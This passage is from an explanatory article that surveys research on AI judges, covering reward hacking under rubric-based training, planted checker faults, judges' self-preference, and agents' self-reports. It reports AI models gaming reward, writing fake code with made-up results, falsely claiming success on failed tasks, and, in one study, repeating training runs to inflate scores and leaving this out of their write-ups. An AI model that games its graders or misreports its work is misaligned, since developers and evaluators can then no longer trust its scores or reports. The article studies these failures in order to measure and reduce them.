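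GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Asking the judges for one verdict at a time changed their agreement with the medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

### Training on a weak judge's score

To train a model on rubric scores, researchers have it write several answers to each question and let the judge score them. The training method in this study, called GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

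advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a judge adds 0.2 to every answer's score, the group mean also rises by 0.2, so no advantage changes and training is unaffected. A judge's errors harm training when they favor some answers over others, because the model can then raise its score by writing more of the favored kind.

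Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and judge (GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B). The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the other settings were the same in every run. Every 25 steps, the panel scored the model's answers to 300 test questions, this time crediting a criterion only if all three members did.

With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the training score rose steeply. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then stalled and was 0.36 at step 450. To find out what the model was still gaining, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

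exploitation rate = Σ *w* × *N* × *U* / Σ *w* × *N*

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the credit is new and 0 if not, and *U* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 if not. Under GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, where most of the new credit was undeserved from the start. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The problem also occurred with larger models. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% on medical questions and rose by about 25 points.

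Counting only unanimous rejections makes the measure conservative. Agreement among several judges is also fairly reliable. In *RubricEval* (2026), four judges who agreed on a criterion were right 96.6% of the time. But noise in GPT-4o-mini's grading may explain part of the rise in the exploitation rate. If it credits a criterion at one checkpoint but not at the next, the credit counts as new each time it returns. Once the model being trained stops improving, fewer of the new credits come from real gains, so the rate would rise even if the model had not learned any new ways to exploit the judge.

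HealthBench provides a separate check because training used none of its questions or rubrics, and a different model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. The table shows the scores of the two medical runs on 1,000 HealthBench questions.

| Training step | Trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores | Trained on GPT-OSS-120B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
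| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The model trained on the weaker judge's scores peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of what it had gained (the paper's text states a quarter, but its published scores imply less). The other model peaked at step 350 and stayed close to that level. Training on the weaker judge's scores did produce a real improvement on this benchmark, and the loss came from continuing after the peak. The training score kept rising during the decline, so it could not be used to detect it.

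### Knowing when to stop without a second judge

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which comes from the trained model's own probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of a word, that could come next. At each checkpoint the researchers put the rubric in the model's prompt and had it write ten answers to each test question. They then computed the probability of those same answers with and without the rubric in the prompt:

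gap = average of (ℓ without rubric − ℓ with rubric)

where ℓ is an answer's average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, because an answer written to fit a rubric is less probable when the rubric is missing. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers unprompted.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and then levelled off or reversed. Under the strong judge, it kept closing until the end. A developer could have used the gap to stop the weak-judge runs at about the right time, without consulting the panel.

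The method works only if the model writes good answers when it has the rubric, which it did in this study. With the rubric in the prompt, even the untrained model earned 0.75 from the panel on medical questions, about twice the highest score that the model trained under the weak judge reached without the rubric. But the gap is defined with the rubric's criteria as the goal, so it can't be used to tell whether those criteria are the wrong ones. Each setting also had only one training run.

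### Why a strong judge still rewarded worse answers

The strong judge's training gains largely survived the panel's check, yet they did not clearly make the answers better. When the panel had the rubric, it preferred the fully trained medical model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions. When the same three judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

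| Quality | Untrained model | Trained on the strong judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues blame the rubrics. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention, but it is hard to list all the ways it might become bloated or misleading. A model can therefore gain many points by adding material, with little risk of losing any.

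After training, the model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the share of content-rewarding criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Longer answers made more claims and therefore more false ones, but the proportion of false claims was not linked to how much of the required content an answer included. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't train on a rebalanced rubric to test the explanation.

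The comparison without a rubric was not neutral either. Its prompt instructed the judges to pay special attention to false claims, to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer, and to score conciseness before giving an overall mark. With these instructions, judges would probably prefer the shorter answers more often than patients would, and no humans compared the two models. Still, completeness was the only quality that improved, and all three judges agreed on the direction. On HealthBench questions, where the trained model's answers were shorter, its overall rating fell by only 0.24.

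Training with a better judge reduced the decline in quality but did not eliminate it. According to GPT-5.4's ratings without a rubric, the overall decline on medical questions was 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. On science questions, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points. The judge's errors and the rubric's gaps both hurt quality, and a stronger judge removes only the harm caused by judging errors.

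A rubric can also contain a mistake, and a judge that follows it then gives the wrong score. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had AI models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question demanded the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant no chance of a benefit. An answer that asserted this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer saying that the evidence gave no such number scored 36.

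Claude Opus 5 then tried to exploit each rubric. It succeeded on 8% of 150 questions when it had written the rubrics itself and on 26% when GPT-5.4-mini had written them. The weaker rubric writer left more loopholes, but the percentages depend heavily on the checker used to decide which answers are dishonest. For one set of 45 rubrics, changing only the checker raised the rate from 33% to 76%.

### Changing the rubric at every step

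Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, looked for a way to keep a cheap judge and limit the damage. They first reproduced the problem by training another model, Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the much more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 both marked the model's answers to questions outside the training set. On difficult HealthBench questions, the score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score for the model fell 22 points from its peak.

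At step 600, GPT-4o-mini credited 87.7% of the positive medical criteria and Sonnet credited 48.7%. GPT-4o-mini gave credit that Sonnet refused in 41.5% of the verdicts, and refused credit that Sonnet would have given in 2.5%. In the comparison with the panel, where an untrained model wrote the answers, GPT-4o-mini's corresponding figures were 10.3% and 6.8%, a net inflation of 3.5 points. The two studies used different questions, rubrics and reference judges, so training may not explain the whole increase. But subtracting those 3.5 points from GPT-4o-mini's score after training would still leave it about 35 points above Sonnet's.

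Rubric Dropout leaves a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each training step. The judge still marks every criterion, but the reward counts only those that remain, always at least three. The same criteria are used for all 16 answers to a question, so their scores stay comparable. Because the selection changes at each step, a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer raises the reward every time.

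Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average lead of 5 points. The first lead is either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second has a standard deviation of about 1.6. Training should therefore reinforce the broad improvement more steadily than the narrow one. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and say they have not established it as the mechanism.

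Dropping about half of the criteria raised Sonnet's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. Peak scores were much closer, so the benefit came mainly from a slower decline. Dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping nothing, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

The medical gain may be noise. Yang and colleagues ran most settings once, but they repeated one medical run with dropout on a 4B model. The first run scored 26.2% and the second 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The 7-point science gain at 8B is more convincing. But GPT-4o-mini still gave undeserved credit on 34.7% of the criteria there at step 600, down from 43.4%, so dropout is at best a partial remedy.

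Rubrics often state the same requirement twice, which weakens dropout. When half of the criteria are dropped at random, both copies are dropped only about a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so both copies are dropped about half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons. The largest gain came from the repeated medical setting, and it would have been a loss of about a point if the first pair of runs had been used.

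### Which errors a model learns to exploit

Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in either judge could not have produced their diverging curves. If Sonnet were always 10 points too strict, its whole curve would be 10 points lower but rise and fall at the same steps. This argument doesn't rule out a bias that changes as the answers change, so they also read the late answers. These consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which supports Sonnet's lower marks.

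Random errors are another case that training can survive. If a judge's mistakes don't depend on what an answer contains, its average score is

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true score

The first term is the same for every answer and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The second shrinks the difference between good and bad answers, just as it shrinks the gap between generators on a benchmark. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that when TPR is above FPR, training on such a judge mostly just takes longer. Otherwise, more training either achieves nothing or makes the model worse. In its experiments, a high FPR was often more damaging than an equally high rate of wrong rejections.

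A model can learn to trigger a judge's errors if they depend on the answer's content, but not if they are random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that this difference matters more than how often a judge errs. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, demonstrated this by training small models on arithmetic with a checker that was perfect except for deliberate faults. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a fault-free checker. When the word was "python", the model began writing imitation code with made-up results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

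The checker's error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly. Egashira and colleagues also had the checker accept answers within a certain distance of the right one. When it accepted near misses on only one side, either too high or too low, the range of accepted errors was halved but the results were worse, apparently because the model learned to err in that direction. A fault in the checker was most harmful when the behavior that triggered it was already common and tended to occur with wrong answers.

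Rubric judges can have similar triggers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. They added a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves or use certain words, and trained Qwen3-4B on the resulting scores. In six of eight settings the model learned to exploit the bias, starting between step 68 and step 478. This happened sooner when the rewarded habit already tended to appear in good answers, because ordinary training then made the habit more common too. In the other two settings the model never learned to exploit the bias, probably because it almost never wrote that way before training. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the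 bonus raised it to 47.4.

Ordinary flaws in a checker may do much less harm than these planted ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained models on programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs through. They report that the leaks added 8.4 points to the training score but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.2. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, so the inflation stayed roughly constant. An evaluator who relied on the training score would still have overstated the model's ability.

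### When accepted errors grow

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when a model's accepted errors increase. Their theory covers judges that accept or reject whole answers and never reject a correct one. If such a judge accepts a share *p* of all answers, and a share *q* of those accepted answers are wrong, the model's true accuracy is *p* × (1 − *q*).

Training raises *p*, but *q* can rise too. If *p* goes from 0.50 to 0.60 while *q* goes from 0.20 to 0.40, the reported score improves by 10 points and true accuracy falls from 0.40 to 0.36. In general, accuracy falls when

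*p* × (rate of change of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of change of *p*)

The left side is the accuracy lost as a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong, and the right side is the accuracy gained from accepting more answers.

Whether *q* rises depends on how the model's parameters would have to change to make each type of answer more likely. Let **g**, **h** and **n** be those directions of change (the gradients of the log-probabilities) for correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Then *q* rises when

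(**h** − **g**) · (**g** − **n**) + *q* × |**h** − **g**|² > 0

The first term is positive when changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones favor accepted errors even more. This might happen if fuller answers are usually better, but padded answers fool the judge most reliably. The second term can't be negative, and it grows as accepted errors become more common, so exploitation can reinforce itself. If the first term is negative enough to outweigh the second, *q* falls, which is one way a flawed judge can remain harmless.

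Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't reveal the accepted errors. The record contains the questions, the answers and the judge's verdicts, and it would be the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong. The self-internalization gap does not contradict this, because it relies on the extra assumption that the model writes good answers when it has the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues needed the panel to confirm this assumption.

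Training therefore can't reliably remove wrong answers that the judge accepts without some outside information about which answers are correct. Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those two digits. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then added labels showing whether accepted answers were correct, and used them to steer the model away from errors without reducing acceptance. The model's answers were correct 97.2% of the time when every accepted answer was labelled, and 95.2% of the time when only a quarter were. A quarter was enough because the task had a single obvious trick. A rubric judge that can be fooled in many ways would probably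 need broader checks.

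## When a model grades its own work

Many scores come from the same model that did the work. An agent decides its task is finished and reports success, or a developer uses one model as both generator and judge to save money. A high self-score can have three causes. The work may be good. The model may have missed an error, because whatever caused the error can also stop the model from noticing it. Or the model may score its own output higher than equally good work by others, which researchers call self-preference.

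Blindness and self-preference both inflate the score, but they need different remedies. An equally capable judge from another company may be enough to remove self-preference. Fixing blindness may require a stronger judge or an answer key.

### Telling blindness from self-preference

To separate the causes, take outputs that are known to be wrong, so that good work can't explain a high score. Then have the author and other judges of similar ability mark them, and compare their false positive rates (FPRs):

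excess = author's FPR − other judges' FPR

If a model accepts 60% of its own wrong answers and the other judges accept 58% of the same answers, the errors are hard to see at that level of ability. If the other judges accept only 30%, the model's acceptance rate is 30 percentage points higher than theirs.

Some of that excess may not be self-preference. The author failed every one of these questions, while a rival of equal overall ability will have got some of them right, which makes the errors easier for it to spot. To allow for this, researchers can show the author the same mistakes in other models' answers. If it accepts 50% of those, about 20 of the 30 points come from its particular blind spots and about 10 from favouring its own text. Published studies usually run only part of this test.

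### Wrong answers against right ones

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested models on maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, all with answers a computer can check. Eleven open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The judges were not shown which model wrote each answer. They saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

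The study measures harmful self-preference by how often the judge prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong and the opponent's is right. It averages this rate over the opponents.

Models that solved more problems were also better judges, and they preferred their own answers more often, usually correctly. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own maths answer and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own in 86% of maths comparisons and 73% of multiple-choice ones. This harmful self-preference rose with capability on maths and multiple-choice questions, but the trend was less clear on programming.

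These percentages are compatible because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose that exactly one answer is correct in each of 1,000 comparisons, and that the judge's own answer is correct in 960 of them. If the judge prefers its own answer in all 960 and in 34 of the other 40, it prefers its own answer 994 times and is right in 960 of those cases, or 96.6%. Its harmful self-preference is 85%, because it prefers its own answer in 34 of the 40 cases where that answer is wrong.

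The rise with capability may not be due to favouritism, though. As a model improves, the questions it still fails are the harder ones, so an inability to see its errors could alone make it stick to its wrong answers more often. The tie rule also matters, because a weak judge whose verdict changes with the order of the answers produces many ties, and a tie never counts as harmful self-preference. Chen and colleagues did not have outside judges compare the same pairs, which would have helped separate these explanations.

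Judges made fewer of these harmful choices when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and models trained to reason at length made the fewest. This fits the explanation that judges make these choices because they don't notice the error, since more reasoning gives them more chances to find it.

### Twenty models and equally good answers

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers of similar quality to remove the question of which model was right. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same request counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

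Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, twice, with the order swapped. As a baseline, it also chose between two equally good answers by other models, one of which the researchers had designated as the target. Its self-preference is

(share of pairs where it picks its own answer both times) − (share where it picks the target both times)

A judge that always sticks to its choice and has no bias would score about 0.5 on both. Here are nine of the twenty models:

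| Judge | Picks its own answer | Picks the target | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.598 | 0.418 | +0.181 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.020 | 0.080 | −0.060 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
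| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the twenty models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no clear bias. Yang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often no less biased, and sometimes more so. The table is at least consistent with that, since DeepSeek-V3.2 was far more biased than the older DeepSeek-V3-0324, and the largest Llama model was further from neutral than the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B. But Llama-3.2-3B is a poor example of neutrality because it almost never picked the same answer in both orders, so its choices could show little beyond a preference for position.

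The method also matched answers only roughly. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on a typical answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. On cases chosen to be difficult, human experts agreed with the method 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equally good. If GPT-5 and Gemini underrate a model's answers, that model will look biased when it correctly prefers its own answers.

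Yang and colleagues cut self-preference in the most biased models by 31.5% on average by changing the prompt. The new prompt had the models pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these criteria was chosen.

### How self-preference can persist as false positives fall

These results are consistent with the evidence that stronger judges accept fewer wrong answers. A judge choosing between two equally good answers can favour its own every time without accepting anything wrong. On wrong answers, self-preference is the difference between how often a judge accepts its own and how often it accepts those of other models, and that difference can stay the same while both rates fall.

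Suppose a weak judge accepts 50% of other models' wrong answers and 60% of its own, while a strong judge accepts 10% of other models' and 20% of its own. Both show the same self-preference, accepting their own wrong answers 10 percentage points more often, but this raises the weak model's self-score more because the weak model makes more errors. If 60% of the weak model's answers and 10% of the strong model's are wrong, self-preference adds 6 points to the weak model's self-score and 1 point to the strong model's.

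### The same answer ranked by its author and by outsiders

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) comes closer to the full test. It compares the rank a model gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank outside judges give the same answer. If the answer is simply good, the outside judges should rank it highly too. Every model ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside judges did, including models whose answers rarely came first. The difference remained after the study accounted for answer order and how generously each judge scores.

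The study compared ranks and did not use answers known to be wrong, so it can't show how much each judge's FPR rises on its own work. Removing the rubric did not weaken the bias, so judges weren't just rewarding answers that happened to match one. Telling judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. A plausible explanation is that the same training shapes what a model writes and what it looks for in an answer.

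If so, other models from the same company should benefit too. In the medical study, judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges on tasks that combine images and text. All of them favoured their own output to some degree, and nine of the twelve pairings between different Qwen-based models also showed a positive bias. This fits with o4-mini's higher marks for OpenAI's proofs, and it means an evaluator can't treat a model from the same family as an outside judge.

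*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten judges score their own and other models' output. Kimi K2.6 gave its own work 1.09 points more on average, while Qwen3.6-35B gave its own 0.90 points less. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for confounding factors. This result and the nine models that disfavoured their own answers make a standard deduction for self-preference a bad idea, because the bias depends on the model and probably on the task.

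### Models that report fewer errors

Some systems ask a model to count its own errors instead of grading itself. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested whether such counts can be compared between models. In their benchmark, MirageBench, a model receives three facts about an invented user and writes something personal, such as a dating profile or a description of the user's home. A model that is told only that someone is a software engineer who climbs and has a cat may write that the person lives in a minimalist apartment.

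Each of 12 models then classified every claim about the user in its own text. A claim counts as an error if it rests on a stereotype or has no basis, but a single common-sense step from the facts is allowed. Claude Opus 4.7 also classified all 143,616 claims. On a sample of 400, it agreed with a human annotator 95% of the time about whether a claim was an error.

| Model | Errors by its own count | Errors by the outside judge |
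|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 33.0% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 49.0% | 37.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Across all 12 models, those with lower self-reported error rates tended to have higher actual error rates, with a rank correlation of −0.60. This estimate is uncertain, as its confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, and the published rates give only −0.33 when Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini are excluded. But even if the true correlation is zero, a low self-reported error rate is no reason to choose one model over another.

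The error rates found by the outside judge lie within 14 points of one another, whereas the models' own counts span 45 points. Most of the variation in self-reports therefore comes from how strictly each model marks itself, which is also Sun and colleagues' explanation. The models' inability to tell evidence from invention is probably not the whole problem, because when the researchers asked them directly what they could infer about a user and on what evidence, the outside judge rejected only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences. The judge might not be neutral towards Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from its own family, which had the second-lowest error rate.

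Self-audits were more useful for comparing a model's own texts with one another. When one text had an above-average error rate and the other a below-average rate, the self-audit identified the worse one from 58% of the time for Qwen3-8B to 83% for Qwen3.6-Plus, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this success may come from recognising error-prone tasks, since descriptions of a home had about twice the error rate of gift suggestions.

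The paper also tests, in a pilot, how models update their notes about a user over eight rounds of conversation. No model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. GPT-5.5 kept the note "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The pilot had only two invented users, and its prompt told the models to keep earlier entries, so it is weak evidence that models won't correct themselves. It doesn't affect the correlation between reported and measured errors.

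### Agents that report success on failed tasks

An agent also scores its own work, pass or fail, when it reports that it has finished a task. *CURA* (2026) compared these reports with the actual outcomes for two agents that each attempted 361 computer tasks. The last row of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 113 | 290 |
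| Successes claimed | 214 | 331 |
| False claims of success | 118 | 64 |
| Failures admitted | 142 | 0 |
| Claims of success that were true | 44.9% | 80.7% |
| Failed tasks reported as successes | 48% | 90% |

The stronger agent's claims of success were much more likely to be true, but only because it solved more tasks. When it failed, it almost always reported success, and it never admitted failure. The two agents come from different makers, so the difference may not be due to capability. Still, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in maths, where stronger models were seldom wrong but stuck to their wrong answers more often.

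Some of these false reports may occur because the model doesn't notice its mistakes as it works. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) had four small open models state their confidence at each step of their reasoning. Their stated confidence stayed between 95% and 100% even at the first wrong step. It did not drop noticeably at more than 98% of the wrong steps in three of the models and more than 91% in Llama-3.1-8B, so an instruction to stop when unsure would rarely have stopped them.

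But blindness can't explain every inflated report. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method of training language models, with 3,000 hours of GPU time each. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. Adjusted for training speed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gains, and Fable's achieved none. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score better by chance, and both reported the inflated figures.

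Both models recognised in their transcripts that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left its own out. The models saw the problem but didn't report it properly, so asking such a model to judge more carefully is not enough. The evaluator has to inspect the logs.

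Self-assessment also goes wrong on work with no single correct answer. The research group Epoch AI tests models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results as it would grade a person's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average of 65% for the two best models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which covers the next round, reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. They may have preferred it because it was theirs, or they may not have seen what made the human work better. The second explanation would be more likely if an equally capable model from another company made the same choice.

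### Training a model on its own verdicts

A developer can also let a model grade its own answers during training. Self-preference may do less harm here than one would expect, because under GRPO the model writes every answer in the group, and giving them all the same bonus changes nothing. A preference for its most typical phrasing would still matter, because some answers use that phrasing more than others.

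Failing to recognize errors does more damage. If the model can't tell an error from a correct step, both earn the same reward, so training doesn't discourage the error. If the answers that contain the error also tend to be longer or more fluent, training may even make it more common. A rubric from a better source can help, but a model that applies rubrics as leniently as Qwen3-30B-A3B would still grade its own training poorly.

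If the grader changes along with the model, the reward can also rise because the grader has become more lenient. Grading with a frozen copy of the original model avoids this, but the copy still misses the errors that the original missed. Either way, the developer needs scores from an independent source to know whether the answers improved.

### What a self-score is good for

A model's self-scores can help an evaluator decide which of its outputs to check first. An admission of failure also deserves more trust than a claim of success. UI-TARS admitted failure on 142 tasks, and at least 125 of those admissions were correct, because it solved only 17 tasks without claiming success. A lack of admissions is weak evidence of success, since Qwen3.7-Plus admitted no failures but failed 71 tasks.

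Self-scores are a bad way to compare two models, or two versions of one model, because the judge changes along with the generator. Suppose an old version is right 40% of the time and, as a judge, accepts 95% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Its self-score is 68%. A new version is right 50% of the time and accepts 95% of its correct answers but only 20% of its wrong ones. Its self-score is 57.5%, which is 10.5 points lower even though its accuracy is 10 points higher.

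If one outside judge from a different family marks both versions, replacing the generator doesn't also change how strict the judge is. That judge may still be too lenient, and its FPR may still differ between the two versions.

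## Reading leaderboards and progress claims scored by an AI judge

People use most published AI scores to compare systems, as when a company reports that its new model beats the old one or a leaderboard ranks systems by a judge's scores. A lenient judge raises most individual scores but usually makes the gap between two scores too small. Progress looks too large mainly when some part of the judging changes between scores.

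### A fixed judge shrinks gains

Take two generators with true pass rates *s*₁ and *s*₂, and let one judge mark both with the same error rates. Each observed score is FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *s*. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the first term:

*p*₂ − *p*₁ = (TPR − FPR) × (*s*₂ − *s*₁)

With the judge in the running example (TPR 0.95, FPR 0.30), the reported gain is therefore 65% of the true gain. When a model improves from 0.40 to 0.90, its reported score rises from 0.56 to 0.885, so readers overestimate the old model and underestimate the improvement.

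This judge can't give an average score below 0.30 or above 0.95. More lenient judges have an even narrower range. At the error rates of Qwen3-VL-30B, the most lenient judge of computer-using agents, an agent that always failed would score 0.54, so every agent would score in the top half of the scale.

Crowding also makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose two models are right 80% and 85% of the time, and each answers its own sample of 500 questions. With perfect marking, the gap is about 2.1 standard errors, just enough to be statistically significant. With the judge from the running example, the scores are 82% and 85.25%, and the gap is only 1.4 standard errors. The evaluator would need more than twice as many questions to bring it back to 2.1.

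### How a judge can create a gain

The formula assumes that both generators face the same error rates. If the FPR goes from FPR₁ to FPR₂ while the TPR stays the same, the reported gain has a second part:

*p*₂ − *p*₁ = (TPR − FPR₁) × (*s*₂ − *s*₁) + (1 − *s*₂) × (FPR₂ − FPR₁)

The first part is the real gain, shrunk as before. The second is a false gain, which is largest when the newer generator still gets many answers wrong.

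Replacing the judge is the simplest way to raise a model's score without improving the model. If a model is right 40% of the time and both the old and new judges accept 95% of correct answers, switching from a judge with a false positive rate of 0.10 to one with a rate of 0.30 raises the score by 12 points, from 0.44 to 0.56.

The same judge can also have a higher FPR on a newer generator. Training against a lenient judge raises the FPR, and trying many versions of a model and keeping the highest-scoring one can raise it too. Suppose the new version is right 45% of the time instead of 40%, but its mistakes are more persuasive and the judge in the running example now accepts 45% of them. The score rises from 0.56 to 0.675, so a gain of 5 points looks like 11.5. This can happen without anyone gaming the judge, because judges tend to accept more of the errors that capable generators make, as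 Zhou and colleagues found in mathematics and Li found in coding.

### Published scores that moved with the judge

In May 2026 the software company Tessl published a benchmark of six models on tasks involving eleven "skills", which are packaged instructions for an AI agent. A colleague then warned its author that judges may favour models from their own family. *Your benchmarks are lying to you, and your judge is to blame!* (Maple, 2026) reports how three judges scored the same benchmark. The table gives each model's score with the skills, and its rank in brackets.

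| Model | Judge: Sonnet | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 94.5 (1) | 89.2 (1) | 96.5 (1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7 (2) | 86.5 (4) | 88.8 (4) |
| GPT-5.3 | 91.9 (3) | 75.7 (5) | 84.0 (5) |
| Composer | 90.5 (4) | 88.0 (3) | 90.3 (3) |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4 (5) | 88.4 (2) | 92.3 (2) |
| GPT-5-codex | 85.1 (6) | 72.9 (6) | 78.1 (6) |

First and last place were both stable, though Maple writes that only first place was. The four models in between changed order. No human marked the work, so the table doesn't show which judge was right about GPT-5.3. Maple thinks its output often nearly met the specification, and that Sonnet gave credit for this.

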